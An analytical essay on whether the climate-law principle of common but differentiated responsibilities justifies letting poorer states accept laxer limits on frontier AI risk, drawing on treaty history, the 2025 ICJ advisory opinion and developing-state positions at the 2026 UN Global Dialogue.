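# Common but differentiated responsibilities and limits on frontier AI risk

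## What a frontier AI risk limit is and who would be bound by it

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is a principle of international environmental law, best known from the climate treaties. It holds that all states share a duty to address a common problem, but that what each state owes depends on its means and how much it contributed to the problem. Applied to limits on the most capable AI systems, the principle raises the question of whether a poorer state may license a system that a richer state would forbid as too dangerous. Suppose a French regulator blocks the release of a model because tests suggest it could help a small group build a biological weapon. A government with a tenth of France's income per head looks at the same tests and is willing to accept the danger for better medical care and faster growth. Whether it may do so depends on what kind of limit, if any, the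 two states have agreed to, and on whether the poorer state has any system to license.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group with contributors from abroad, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no figure for model size or training compute. Because a model can drop out of the frontier within a year or two without becoming any safer, a limit has to refer to what a system can do, whatever its current rank.

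Catastrophic risk is the probability of harm that crosses borders and either kills very many people or cannot be undone. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists four dangers that recur in the rules of rival powers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can no longer control. Manipulation fits the definition of catastrophic risk only in extreme cases.

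Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a state or other body is willing to accept in return for benefits. A risk limit is a rule that sets the highest risk allowed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the technical literature often uses the two terms interchangeably. Between states, however, the limit can differ from a government's tolerance. A government with a high tolerance may still sign a strict limit because it wants others to keep to it or because it gets money and technology in exchange. A cautious government may have to live with the consequences of a neighbour's lax limit.

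### Four ways to write a limit

The most direct limit caps the annual probability of harm of a given severity. Older industries have numerical limits of this kind, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts two of them with AI. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI treaty might cap the chance of a mass-casualty event at 1 in 100,000 a year, but its drafters would have to specify whether the cap applied to each model, each developer, each state or the whole world. Ten developers who each reached a cap of 1 in 100,000 would together create an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000, if their failures were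 independent.

A capability threshold is an ability that a system must not have, or must not have without extra protection. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets the threshold where a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber-attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This doesn't specify how much additional harm, or how likely. The paper gives that developer a score of 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance and calls for a stated maximum, ideally in probabilities and in lives or money lost.

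A compute cap limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. A treaty might forbid any training run above 10²⁷ operations. Existing law is milder and uses compute thresholds to impose extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider may go ahead but must meet stricter requirements.

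The last form prescribes safeguards rather than limiting a system's power. A rule might allow the release of any model that has passed an outside evaluation and that its developer can reliably shut down. Safety regulators have long used a similar but looser requirement, that risk be kept "as low as reasonably practicable". A poorer state would soon ask for whom the safeguards must be practicable, and at whose expense.

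Capability, compute and safeguards are all proxies for the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can yet measure well. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of plant records and known failure rates. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and the World Internet Conference group found that the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues argued that training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, although regulators can measure it easily and forecast it early. They judged that capabilities track risk better and are easier to evaluate than risk itself. Direct estimates address risk itself, but they considered these too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They advised choosing an acceptable level of risk, using it to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds. Practice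 has changed little since then. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described capability thresholds as the usual criterion.

This matters for any scheme that gives different states different limits. If France limited its developers to 10²⁵ operations and Kenya limited its own to 10²⁶, nobody could say whether Kenya had accepted twice the risk or a thousand times as much. Compute figures also become outdated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10²⁶ above the frontier of its day and warned that better data and algorithms raise capability without more compute. By the middle of 2026, GCSP reported, South Korean and Chinese rule-makers were using roughly that figure to identify the most advanced systems.

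Many developers assess marginal risk instead of absolute probabilities. Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds relative to a baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. Each increase then looks small even as the total risk grows. A state that asked to allow only slightly more risk than its neighbour would have the same problem, because the neighbour's level also changes.

### Who sets limits in late 2026

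Developers set most of the thresholds that determine whether a model is released. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies committed to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could define it by capability, estimated risk or safeguards. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

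Public law imposes duties around these decisions more often than it forbids anything. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to GCSP, California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report such incidents within about 72 hours. A federal executive order of June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing and directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

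Congress may go further. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill still pending in late November, would cover developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models outright, which would be much closer to the refusal in the opening example. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of the coming effort is still unclear.

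The latest declaration between states is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is on the list, which remains open. The preamble, in both the Canadian copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global", but the operative promise is to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Two signatory governments could therefore hold their developers to quite different limits without breaking this promise. The French safety group CeSIA complains that the text lacks teeth, according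 to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

No binding global limit on frontier AI risk exists, so no global rule stops a poorer state from allowing what a richer one forbids. Chesterman calls the international response to AI "overwhelmingly non-binding" and says the main gap is the lack of red lines for systems that humans could neither control nor contain. Even on the narrower matter of autonomous weapons, talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). However, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai that month to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead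 on AI Safety* (2026), and the next AI summit meets in Geneva in June 2027. The dispute is therefore about a limit that states might still agree on.

### Which states have something to license

A treaty would bind states, and each state would have to bind the developers and data centres on its territory. Few states have frontier developers or data centres that can train frontier models. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China has DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and several others. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, both smaller, and the United Arab Emirates has G42, which publishes its own risk framework. The largest computing clusters are mostly in the United States, with China second, while the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large ones. Almost all of Africa and Latin America lacks both a frontier developer and a cluster that can train a frontier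 model. The distribution of computing power can change because chips pass through third countries. Lau and colleagues mention allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, helped to supply restricted chips to China.

A state without an AI developer can still affect whether a limit works, because it can authorise the use of foreign models and host companies that find the rules elsewhere too strict. Chesterman expects companies to look for permissive jurisdictions. But a licence means little unless someone in the licensing state can judge the model. The World Internet Conference group examined the public record of 24 countries and found that only five had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risk and controlling deployment. High-income countries did better overall. Only three of the 24 were low- or lower-middle-income countries, so the evidence about the poorest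 states is thin, but those three were especially weak in technical evaluation. A government that can't evaluate a model can't knowingly choose a higher risk, because it doesn't know how large the risk is.

"Developing state" is also a very loose label. China, India, the Gulf monarchies and Malawi all stood outside the list of developed countries when the climate convention divided the world in 1992. On AI they have little in common:

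- China has frontier developers, large clusters and its own technical standards for advanced systems. A laxer limit for China would apply to a good part of the frontier itself.
- India has a far lower income per head, many engineers and a huge market, but no developer at the frontier. PYMNTS summarises a proposal that India and other middle powers should make access to their markets conditional on safety tests, which is a power that most poor states lack.
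- The Gulf states have capital, energy and, in several cases, incomes at or above the European level. What they are short of is developers, and they can afford to attract them.
- Malawi belongs to the least developed countries, a UN category for states with low incomes, weak health and education, and economies that shocks easily upset. It would meet frontier AI as an importer.

An exemption for all developing states would thus mainly benefit China, which needs it least, and would do almost nothing for Malawi, which has no model to release. Developed and developing countries also disagree sharply about what makes AI dangerous, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, but this does not establish that everyone within either group has the same tolerance for risk.

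### What could differ from state to state

Under differentiated responsibilities, countries could differ in the limit they must meet, when they must meet it, how much of the cost they bear and how much say they have in setting it. An example of such a limit is a treaty ban on releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

| What differs | How the treaty might treat poorer states |
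|---|---|
| The limit | They may release models that give more help to a novice than richer states allow |
| The date | They apply the same bar as everyone else, but five years later |
| The cost | They apply the same bar at once, and richer states pay for the laboratories and inspectors |
| The say | They apply the same bar at once, and hold a guaranteed share of votes in the body that sets and revises it |

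A uniform ceiling is a single risk limit that applies to every state in the same terms. A differentiated limit is laxer for some states than for others. A differentiated burden keeps the limit common but gives states different deadlines, costs, reporting duties or entitlements to help. A differentiated burden can also differentiate the limit for a time when deadlines differ. A state with five extra years to comply has a laxer limit during those years, and if someone releases a dangerous model in the third year, the common limit takes effect too late to prevent it. Paying a state's testing costs does not loosen its limit.

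States could share in the decision under either arrangement, since a body with equal votes could adopt a uniform ceiling or a differentiated limit. Most states have little say at present. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count in which only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. Under a future treaty, any of those hundred could receive a late deadline and full funding and still have had no part in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

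## How differentiated responsibility works in climate law and which of its reasons fit AI

Governments adopted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in 1992, in a climate treaty and in a declaration at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They changed its form twice, at Kyoto in 1997 and in Paris in 2015. Under each version, poorer states have to do less to cut emissions, but the limit on warming is the same for everyone. A government that cites climate law in support of a laxer AI limit therefore has to explain whether an AI limit is more like a duty to cut emissions or like the limit on warming.

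### From Rio to Paris

Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) gives two reasons for asking more of rich states. It says that states have differentiated responsibilities because of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". It also says that developed countries acknowledge a responsibility based on the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they have. Governments immediately disagreed about which reason counted. In an attached statement, the United States accepted a leading role because of its wealth and expertise, but rejected any reading that implied legal liability or reduced developing countries' responsibilities.

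Climate negotiators considered basing each state's obligations on measurable criteria. A 1991 United Nations negotiating text includes several options, such as emissions per head, emissions per unit of national income, and access to carbon-free energy, in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The final treaty, the Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which the United Nations (1992) adopted a month before the Rio summit, uses lists of countries instead.

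Article 3(1) of the convention pairs differentiated responsibilities with "respective capabilities" and therefore calls on developed countries to take the lead. Past emissions appear only in the preamble, which notes that developed countries produced the largest share. Article 4 requires all parties to have national climate programmes. The states in Annex I (the developed countries and the former communist economies of Europe) must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. The richer Annex I states, listed in Annex II, must help pay for developing countries' climate measures.

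The Kyoto Protocol turned the general aim into numerical targets, but only for 37 listed states and the European Union. Together they had to bring average emissions in 2008–2012 to 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Individual targets varied. The EU had to cut its emissions by 8 per cent, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8 per cent. Developing states had no numerical targets. A second round of targets ended on 31 December 2020, the same day the amendment that created it came into force. Governments have not agreed on a third round.

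The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* of 2015 has no annexes. Every party, rich or poor, must submit a climate plan every five years, and each plan must go further than the last. The treaty still distinguishes developed from developing countries, but it doesn't define either. It also qualifies the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities with the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances", which the American and Chinese governments had used in a joint announcement in 2014. The principle lost some more force in the last days of the talks. In a draft that OKFN Labs published, parties would implement the agreement "in accordance with" the principle, but the final text changed this to "to reflect".

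### The Court's opinion of July 2025

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the highest court of the United Nations, interpreted these texts in an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one was unanimous, and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts only five unanimous advisory opinions in the Court's nearly 80-year history.

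According to the Court, CBDR guides the interpretation of treaties and of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. It creates no obligations of its own. It mainly affects due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent significant harm. The Court considers the standard of care "stringent" for every state because the danger from climate change is so serious, but what it requires of each state depends on that state's past emissions, level of development and means. A poor state must use all the means it has, however limited, and cannot obtain "a general exemption" because of its poverty.

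The Court declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle between states because none of the climate treaties contains it. Past emissions raise the effort a state must make now, but they do not automatically give other states a claim to payment. A developing state seeking payment from the leading AI powers for the dangers they have created would find less support in climate law than the phrase "historical responsibility" suggests.

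### What poorer states may do differently

The treaties differentiate emission cuts, timing, finance and reporting, and they have done so in two quite different ways.

| What differs | Under the 1992 convention and Kyoto | Under Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts | Only listed states must limit their emissions, and Kyoto gives them numerical targets | Every state sets a target; developed states should cut their total emissions, and developing states may move towards this over time |
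| Timing | Developed states act first | Developing states' emissions may peak later |
| Finance | Annex II states pay the full agreed costs of poorer states' reports and the agreed extra costs of their climate measures | Developed states must provide finance, and others may do so voluntarily |
| Reporting | Annex I states owe a first report within six months, other states within three years, and the least developed countries when they choose | All states report under one system, with flexibility for developing states that lack capacity |

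The duties also differ in legal force. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries "should" lead on emission cuts but "shall" provide finance. The treaty sets no amount, but the Court held that the finance must be enough to allow the world to reach the temperature goal.

Differentiated responsibility in climate law hardly concerns votes. All parties belong to the convention's main decision-making body. The convention also requires "equitable and balanced representation" in its financial mechanism, so recipients help decide how donors' money is spent. In an AI treaty, a similar rule could give Malawi a voice over the budget for testing laboratories, but it would not give Malawi any special weight in deciding how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

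### One temperature goal for everyone

The single objective in Article 2 of the 1992 convention is to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Under the Paris Agreement, parties aim to hold warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court found that this goal is addressed to all parties as a whole and that, after decisions at the 2021 and 2023 climate conferences, 1.5°C is the primary target. National plans may differ in ambition, but together they must be capable of meeting that target. Neither treaty sets a weaker temperature goal for poorer states.

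The single temperature goal is weaker evidence against letting states tolerate different levels of risk than it first seems. The planet has one average temperature, so India could never have had a separate limit. Negotiators didn't consider a laxer goal for poor countries and reject it on principle. The climate case does show that when a danger is shared, a state can't raise the level it accepts without raising it for everyone else.

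Governments also disagreed about the common figure. The Alliance of Small Island States, whose members include the Maldives and Tuvalu, campaigned for 1.5°C before the Copenhagen conference of 2009, and many of the least developed countries joined them. Warming of 2°C rather than 1.5°C could make low-lying atolls uninhabitable. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia resisted the lower figure, and China and India worried about its effect on their growth. The Copenhagen conference produced a political text with 2°C as its benchmark, and six years later governments compromised in Paris on wording that included both numbers.

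Tolerance for warming differed most sharply within the developing world. The most vulnerable poor states wanted a stricter limit for everyone, because a country like Tuvalu could not protect itself by restricting only its own emissions. Poorer states may be equally divided over AI. A country with few hospital beds and poorly defended power grids has more to fear from an engineered epidemic or a large cyberattack than one with good hospitals and skilled engineers. It might accept more risk because it badly needs growth, or less because it would recover so slowly, so we can't predict its position from income alone.

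The Court noted that even 1.5°C of warming, the limit states had agreed on, is not considered safe, according to *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*, a summary by the Canadian research institute IISD. At that level of warming, an island state will suffer more than Switzerland. A common limit can therefore leave some states with far more of the harm, and the same would be true of a common limit on AI.

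A government that wants a laxer limit can still rely on Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration, which recognises that some countries' environmental standards may be "inappropriate and of unwarranted economic and social cost" to others, especially developing ones. The preamble to the climate convention repeats the point. This supports different standards, and it suits dangers that stay within the country setting the standard. If a city accepts dirtier air in return for factory jobs, largely the same people breathe the air and get the jobs.

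Principle 2 of the same declaration makes every state responsible for ensuring that activities under its control don't damage the environment of other states, with no exception for poor states. Principle 14 asks states to discourage the transfer of severely harmful activities from one country to another. An AI company that moved to a permissive country to release a model its home government had forbidden would be making a similar transfer.

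The other is the treatment of national emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide from India warms the planet as much as a tonne from Germany, yet the Kyoto Protocol capped only Germany's emissions. It limited how much richer states could add to a shared danger, but not how much poorer states could. If a national limit on AI is like a national limit on emissions, climate law is a precedent for setting laxer limits for poorer states.

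Global warming is the sum of billions of small contributions, so emissions cuts in Germany can make room for higher emissions in India. But a single badly guarded model might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, and extra caution in Germany would not offset it. Where the danger works this way, a national AI limit is more like the temperature goal, which all countries share, than an emissions target, which differs between countries.

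### Fixed lists and the case of China

The 1992 lists soon became outdated. China produced roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 1992, overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006, and now produces close to a third of the total. Its emissions per head are higher than the EU's. But it has never been in either annex, and it had no target under Kyoto.

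The US Senate objected to this before Kyoto was signed, voting 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any agreement that set new limits for developed countries without setting limits for developing ones in the same period. The United States never ratified the protocol. China and India replied that rich countries had caused most of the problem, that their own people were still much poorer, and that American emissions per head were far higher. Each side relied on a different part of Principle 7. The 1992 lists looked absurd given China's present means, but much more reasonable given its past emissions.

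The convention has no workable way to settle the dispute. It has no graduation rule, under which a state would lose special treatment once it passed a set level of income or capability. A state can be added to an annex only with its consent. Singapore and Qatar, two of the world's richest countries per head, are still in neither annex.

The Court was more flexible in 2025. It placed the most developed states, with large past emissions and ample resources, at one end of a spectrum and the least developed at the other. Between them it recognised states that have "progressed considerably" since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act. China fits this description, though the opinion doesn't name it. The Court read the phrase about national circumstances to mean that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static". A state must take more care as its economy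 and capacity grow.

Even past contribution has shifted. The Court cites figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, showing that about 42 per cent of all human greenhouse gas emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came from 1990 onwards. A list that accurately reflected historical responsibility in 1992 would need revision for that reason too.

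But the Court set no threshold, and no institution decides when a state has crossed one. This matters most for climate finance. In 2024, governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year, asking developed countries to take the lead and leaving contributions from developing countries voluntary, which suited China. China has moved further on emissions. In September 2025 it promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035.

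A fixed list of states in an AI treaty would go out of date faster than the one in climate law. China took about 14 years to go from a modest share of world emissions to the largest. A state with money and electricity can build a large data centre in a year or two, and a developer can move to another state with its staff and its model. A list of developing states would give China a laxer limit from the start, while a list of states that already have frontier developers would soon omit newcomers. It would be safer to tie special treatment to something inspectors can check each year, such as the computing power on a state's territory, and to end it automatically when the state passes a set threshold. Governments would have to agree to that rule before they knew whom it would affect, because a state that already has an exemption has strong reason to block any rule that would end it.

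### Past contribution

Of the reasons for CBDR, past contribution is the hardest to apply to AI. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that part of what British factories emitted in 1900 is still warming the planet, so a country's old emissions add to the present danger. Old AI models mostly don't add to the present danger from AI. A language model from 2019 adds almost nothing to the chance of a catastrophe today, and it adds nothing if its owner deletes the last copy.

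Some contributions do last. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, can never recall them. Training methods stay known once researchers have described them. A company that starts a race may also draw in rivals who keep racing after it has slowed down. These are reasonable meanings of "past contribution", but they are hard to measure and lead to odd results. Canadian universities did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's systems, yet few people would conclude that Canada owes the world more than France does, particularly as the same work has helped doctors and translators everywhere.

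Most of the risk from frontier AI lies in systems that nobody has built yet, so the law on preventing harm is more useful here than the idea of historical debt. According to the Court, the duty of prevention applies even where no damage has happened, if there is a risk of significant harm in future. A state must take more care when the possible harm is more likely or more serious. On this view, the relevant contribution is the risk that a state's developers are creating now, and the heaviest duties would fall on the United States and China.

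The Court's opinion concerned the environment, and nobody has yet tested whether its reasoning extends to AI. But the opinion relies partly on a broader rule from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In that case, the Court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships and killed sailors. A government that knows a company in its territory is about to release a model capable of mass harm is in a comparable position.

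None of this yet supports a looser limit for other countries. Suppose that American developers create a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of a global catastrophe. That is a strong reason to demand more of the United States, such as independent tests, better protection against theft, money for inspectors in other countries, or a halt to some projects. A Kenyan government might go further and argue that Kenya is entitled to create the same risk, because Americans have been getting rich by endangering Kenyans.

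The complaint is fair, but the proposed remedy would be unfair to other countries. If Kenya creates a separate risk of the same size, the total rises to about 2 in 1,000 a year, and people in Malawi, who gained nothing from either programme, live with both risks. Kenya has a better claim to compensation, a share of the gains, or a reduction in the risk that Americans impose on it.

Climate law could be cited as a precedent for this kind of reasoning, since it let developing countries' emissions grow, but poorer states had an additional argument there. Only a limited amount of carbon dioxide can enter the air before warming passes 1.5°C, and rich countries had already used up much of that allowance. Late developers were asking for some of what was left. Past AI risk doesn't use up an allowance in this way. If the world gets through a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the danger in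 the following year is neither larger nor smaller because of it. The leaders in AI did gain knowledge, customers and money from the years without limits. Others can object to that head start, but a laxer safety limit is only one possible response.

### Capacity to act

The capacity argument fits AI much better, since most of the means to test frontier models are in rich countries. The climate convention requires the developed states listed in its Annex II to pay the agreed full costs of developing countries' reports. An AI treaty could likewise oblige states with frontier developers to pay for evaluation in states without them.

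A poor state's limited capacity justifies help and some extra time for tasks that cost money, but it doesn't justify a higher limit on risk. A government needs experts and equipment to test whether a model can assist with biological weapons, but refusing a licence to a model that has failed the test takes a law and some resolve. The refusal may deprive the country of a useful product, but that loss concerns the country's needs, not its capacity.

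Weak capacity can even be a reason for a stricter rule, since a government without its own evaluators should be slower to approve a model that no competent body has examined. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, however, states apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", which could mean that less capable states may take fewer precautions. But poverty doesn't excuse a government for ignoring a warning, and the Court endorsed the view that a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of a risk.

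The Court's treatment of ignorance poses a harder problem for AI. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it, its failure to prevent harm may not count as a lack of due diligence. For climate change this is humane and fairly safe, since the excused state is usually a small emitter, but with AI the excused failure might be the one that allows a catastrophe. A treaty could reasonably forgive a poor government for missing a danger in an imported model, but it would also need another body to look for the danger in that government's place.

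Capacity also has to be measured in AI specifically. By that measure, the Gulf states and India are too capable to be grouped with Malawi in a scheme that pays for evaluators.

### Need for development

Of the reasons for differentiated responsibility, the need for development has the strongest wording in the treaties. Article 4(7) of the 1992 convention recognises that development and the eradication of poverty are the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. The convention's preamble accepts that their energy use will have to grow. The reasoning is that people who need energy for basics such as household electricity have a better claim to emit than people who use it for luxuries such as heated swimming pools.

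The American philosopher Henry Shue developed this into an argument in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). A rice field and a sports car may warm the planet by the same amount, but a farming family can't give up the rice. Shue therefore objected to plans that would cut emissions wherever it was cheapest. Cuts are often cheapest among the poor, so such a plan could take away their necessities to let richer people keep their luxuries. He thought a fair treaty would protect the emissions people need for a minimally decent life and make the cuts elsewhere.

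Some uses of AI might qualify as subsistence. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis could save lives in a district without a radiologist. A tool that writes advertising copy for a sports brand does not qualify. If governments had to give up one of the two for safety, Shue's argument implies that they should keep the X-ray program.

However, governments rarely face that choice. Farmers can't easily grow rice without emitting methane, but an AI model can read an X-ray without being able to design a virus. A limit aimed at catastrophic capabilities would not affect most medical and farming tools, so the need for those tools doesn't justify raising it. Shue made a similar point about energy in later work. He argued that poor people need energy rather than emissions, so if clean energy is affordable, their claim is to clean energy. The equivalent for AI is a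 claim to safe and useful models at a price that poorer countries can afford.

The difficult cases are those where the benefit and the danger come from the same ability. A model that is good at designing vaccines may also be good at making viruses more dangerous. Suppose such a model could prevent 50,000 deaths a year from a disease that hardly exists in rich countries. If it were forbidden, those people would die, and they are not the people who worry most about its misuse. This is the best argument for flexibility based on the climate analogy.

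But Shue's distinction concerns uses and the people who depend on them, not states. A wealthy investor in Nairobi who wants an unrestricted model for a trading firm has no subsistence claim, even though Kenya is poor. A laboratory working on malaria has one whether it is in Kenya or Switzerland. The argument therefore supports controlled access to a dangerous model for approved medical work, under the same conditions in every country. It also suggests that if the world can tolerate only so much danger, developers should give up luxury projects first. It doesn't support a general licence for any company operating in a developing state.

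Drafters of an AI treaty would have to be careful with another part of Article 4(7), which makes the extent of developing countries' action depend on whether developed countries deliver the promised money and technology. In climate policy this is a fair bargain that gives developing countries some leverage, although emissions rise if developed countries don't pay. The same condition in an AI treaty would let safeguards lapse whenever a donor missed a payment, endangering people in the country still waiting for the money as well as people elsewhere.

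## What developing states and their advocates have asked for in AI talks

Two coalitions of civil society groups have asked governments to apply common but differentiated responsibilities to AI. Both wrote for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss AI rules but don't negotiate a treaty. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Neither coalition asked for a looser limit on catastrophic risk for poorer states. Developing countries' governments have mainly asked for money, technology and a part in writing the rules, although some of their wording would also suit a government that wanted a looser limit.

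### The coalitions that invoke the principle

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that campaigns on digital policy for people in the Global South, wants governments to recognise CBDR as "a ground norm for international AI governance". Its written submission of 7 May, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), bases this on international solidarity and the need to redress the effects of "extractivism", by which it means the taking of data, labour, knowledge and natural resources from poorer countries.

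In July the Forum repeated the demand in a joint statement with the Global South Alliance. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). CIPESA, an African member of the Alliance, published the full text as *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). Under the heading of CBDR, the coalitions argue that the rules on trade, tax and intellectual property move wealth from South to North and leave developing countries unable to build their own digital infrastructure. They want "global commitments to underwrite" AI infrastructure and models led by people in the South. Under a separate heading, they ask for a public computing facility in the form of a network of research centres, which they call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory.

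This argument rests on past economic contributions. The coalitions complain about badly paid data work and about the land, water and minerals used for AI systems that mostly enrich others. Richer countries could make up for that with money, fairer tax rules or computing power. The complaint does not entitle a poorer state to expose other people to more danger.

On safety, the two coalitions want stricter rules for everyone. In a joint statement, they call for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and remote biometric recognition. In its May submission, the Forum also asked for binding standards in place of voluntary safety commitments, mandatory risk assessments for high-risk systems, and the precautionary approach as "the baseline" for developing and deploying AI. The Rio Declaration softens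 that approach for poorer states with the phrase "according to their capabilities", which the Forum left out.

Most of the systems on the moratorium list threaten privacy and equal treatment, and only the weapons come close to posing a catastrophic risk. A group that wants to ban social scoring may have no view on a model that can help design a virus. In its separate submission of 30 April, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asked the Dialogue to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and objected to rules shaped mainly by "hypothetical future risks", so it would be wrong to count the Alliance as a supporter of a strict limit on frontier models.

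However, the Alliance warned of "ethics dumping", the use of experimental AI in countries with no rules against it. Anyone with that worry has good reason to oppose a looser limit for their own country, since it would attract those experiments. The Alliance did praise climate governance for letting states adapt their responses to "different responsibilities and contexts", and it wanted shared safeguards without uniform rules. It didn't say whether a ceiling on catastrophic risk would be one of the shared safeguards.

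### What governments have asked for

The Group of 77 (G77) is a coalition of more than 130 developing states that usually speaks together with China at the UN. It made four statements on the Dialogue between January and July 2026, and none of them mentions CBDR, which the group has defended in climate talks for decades. It came closest in July, when it asked for respect for "national circumstances", a phrase that also qualifies the principle in the Paris Agreement. The group may have left CBDR out because a principle that requires the most from the states creating most of the danger would require a good deal from China.

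The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run in Geneva, made its own requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The UN's *Thematic discussion 3* is an automatic transcript of the Dialogue's session on safety, which Costa Rica's representative co-chaired. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements that eleven governments made during the General Assembly's week of speeches in September. The demands are spread very unevenly across the four things that a treaty could differentiate.

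| What could differ | What developing states and their advocates want |
|---|---|
| The limit | Worldwide moratoria on some systems (the two coalitions); "policy space" and respect for national circumstances (G77); compatible rules instead of uniform ones (South Centre) |
| The date | Time to phase in common procedures as national institutions become able to run them (Costa Rica) |
| The cost | Public computing, money for local models, and fairer trade and tax rules (the two coalitions); finance, training and technology transfer (G77); compulsory technology transfer (South Centre); affordable access (Bangladesh) |
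| The say | A strong voice in norms and standards (G77); a part in setting safety approaches and evaluations (South Centre); a role in making the rules (Barbados, South Africa) |

Most of the requests concern cost. In January, the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asked for finance, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". In April, the G77 complained that the draft programme for the Dialogue left out the proposed Global Fund on AI, and asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for such a fund (Berker, 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*).

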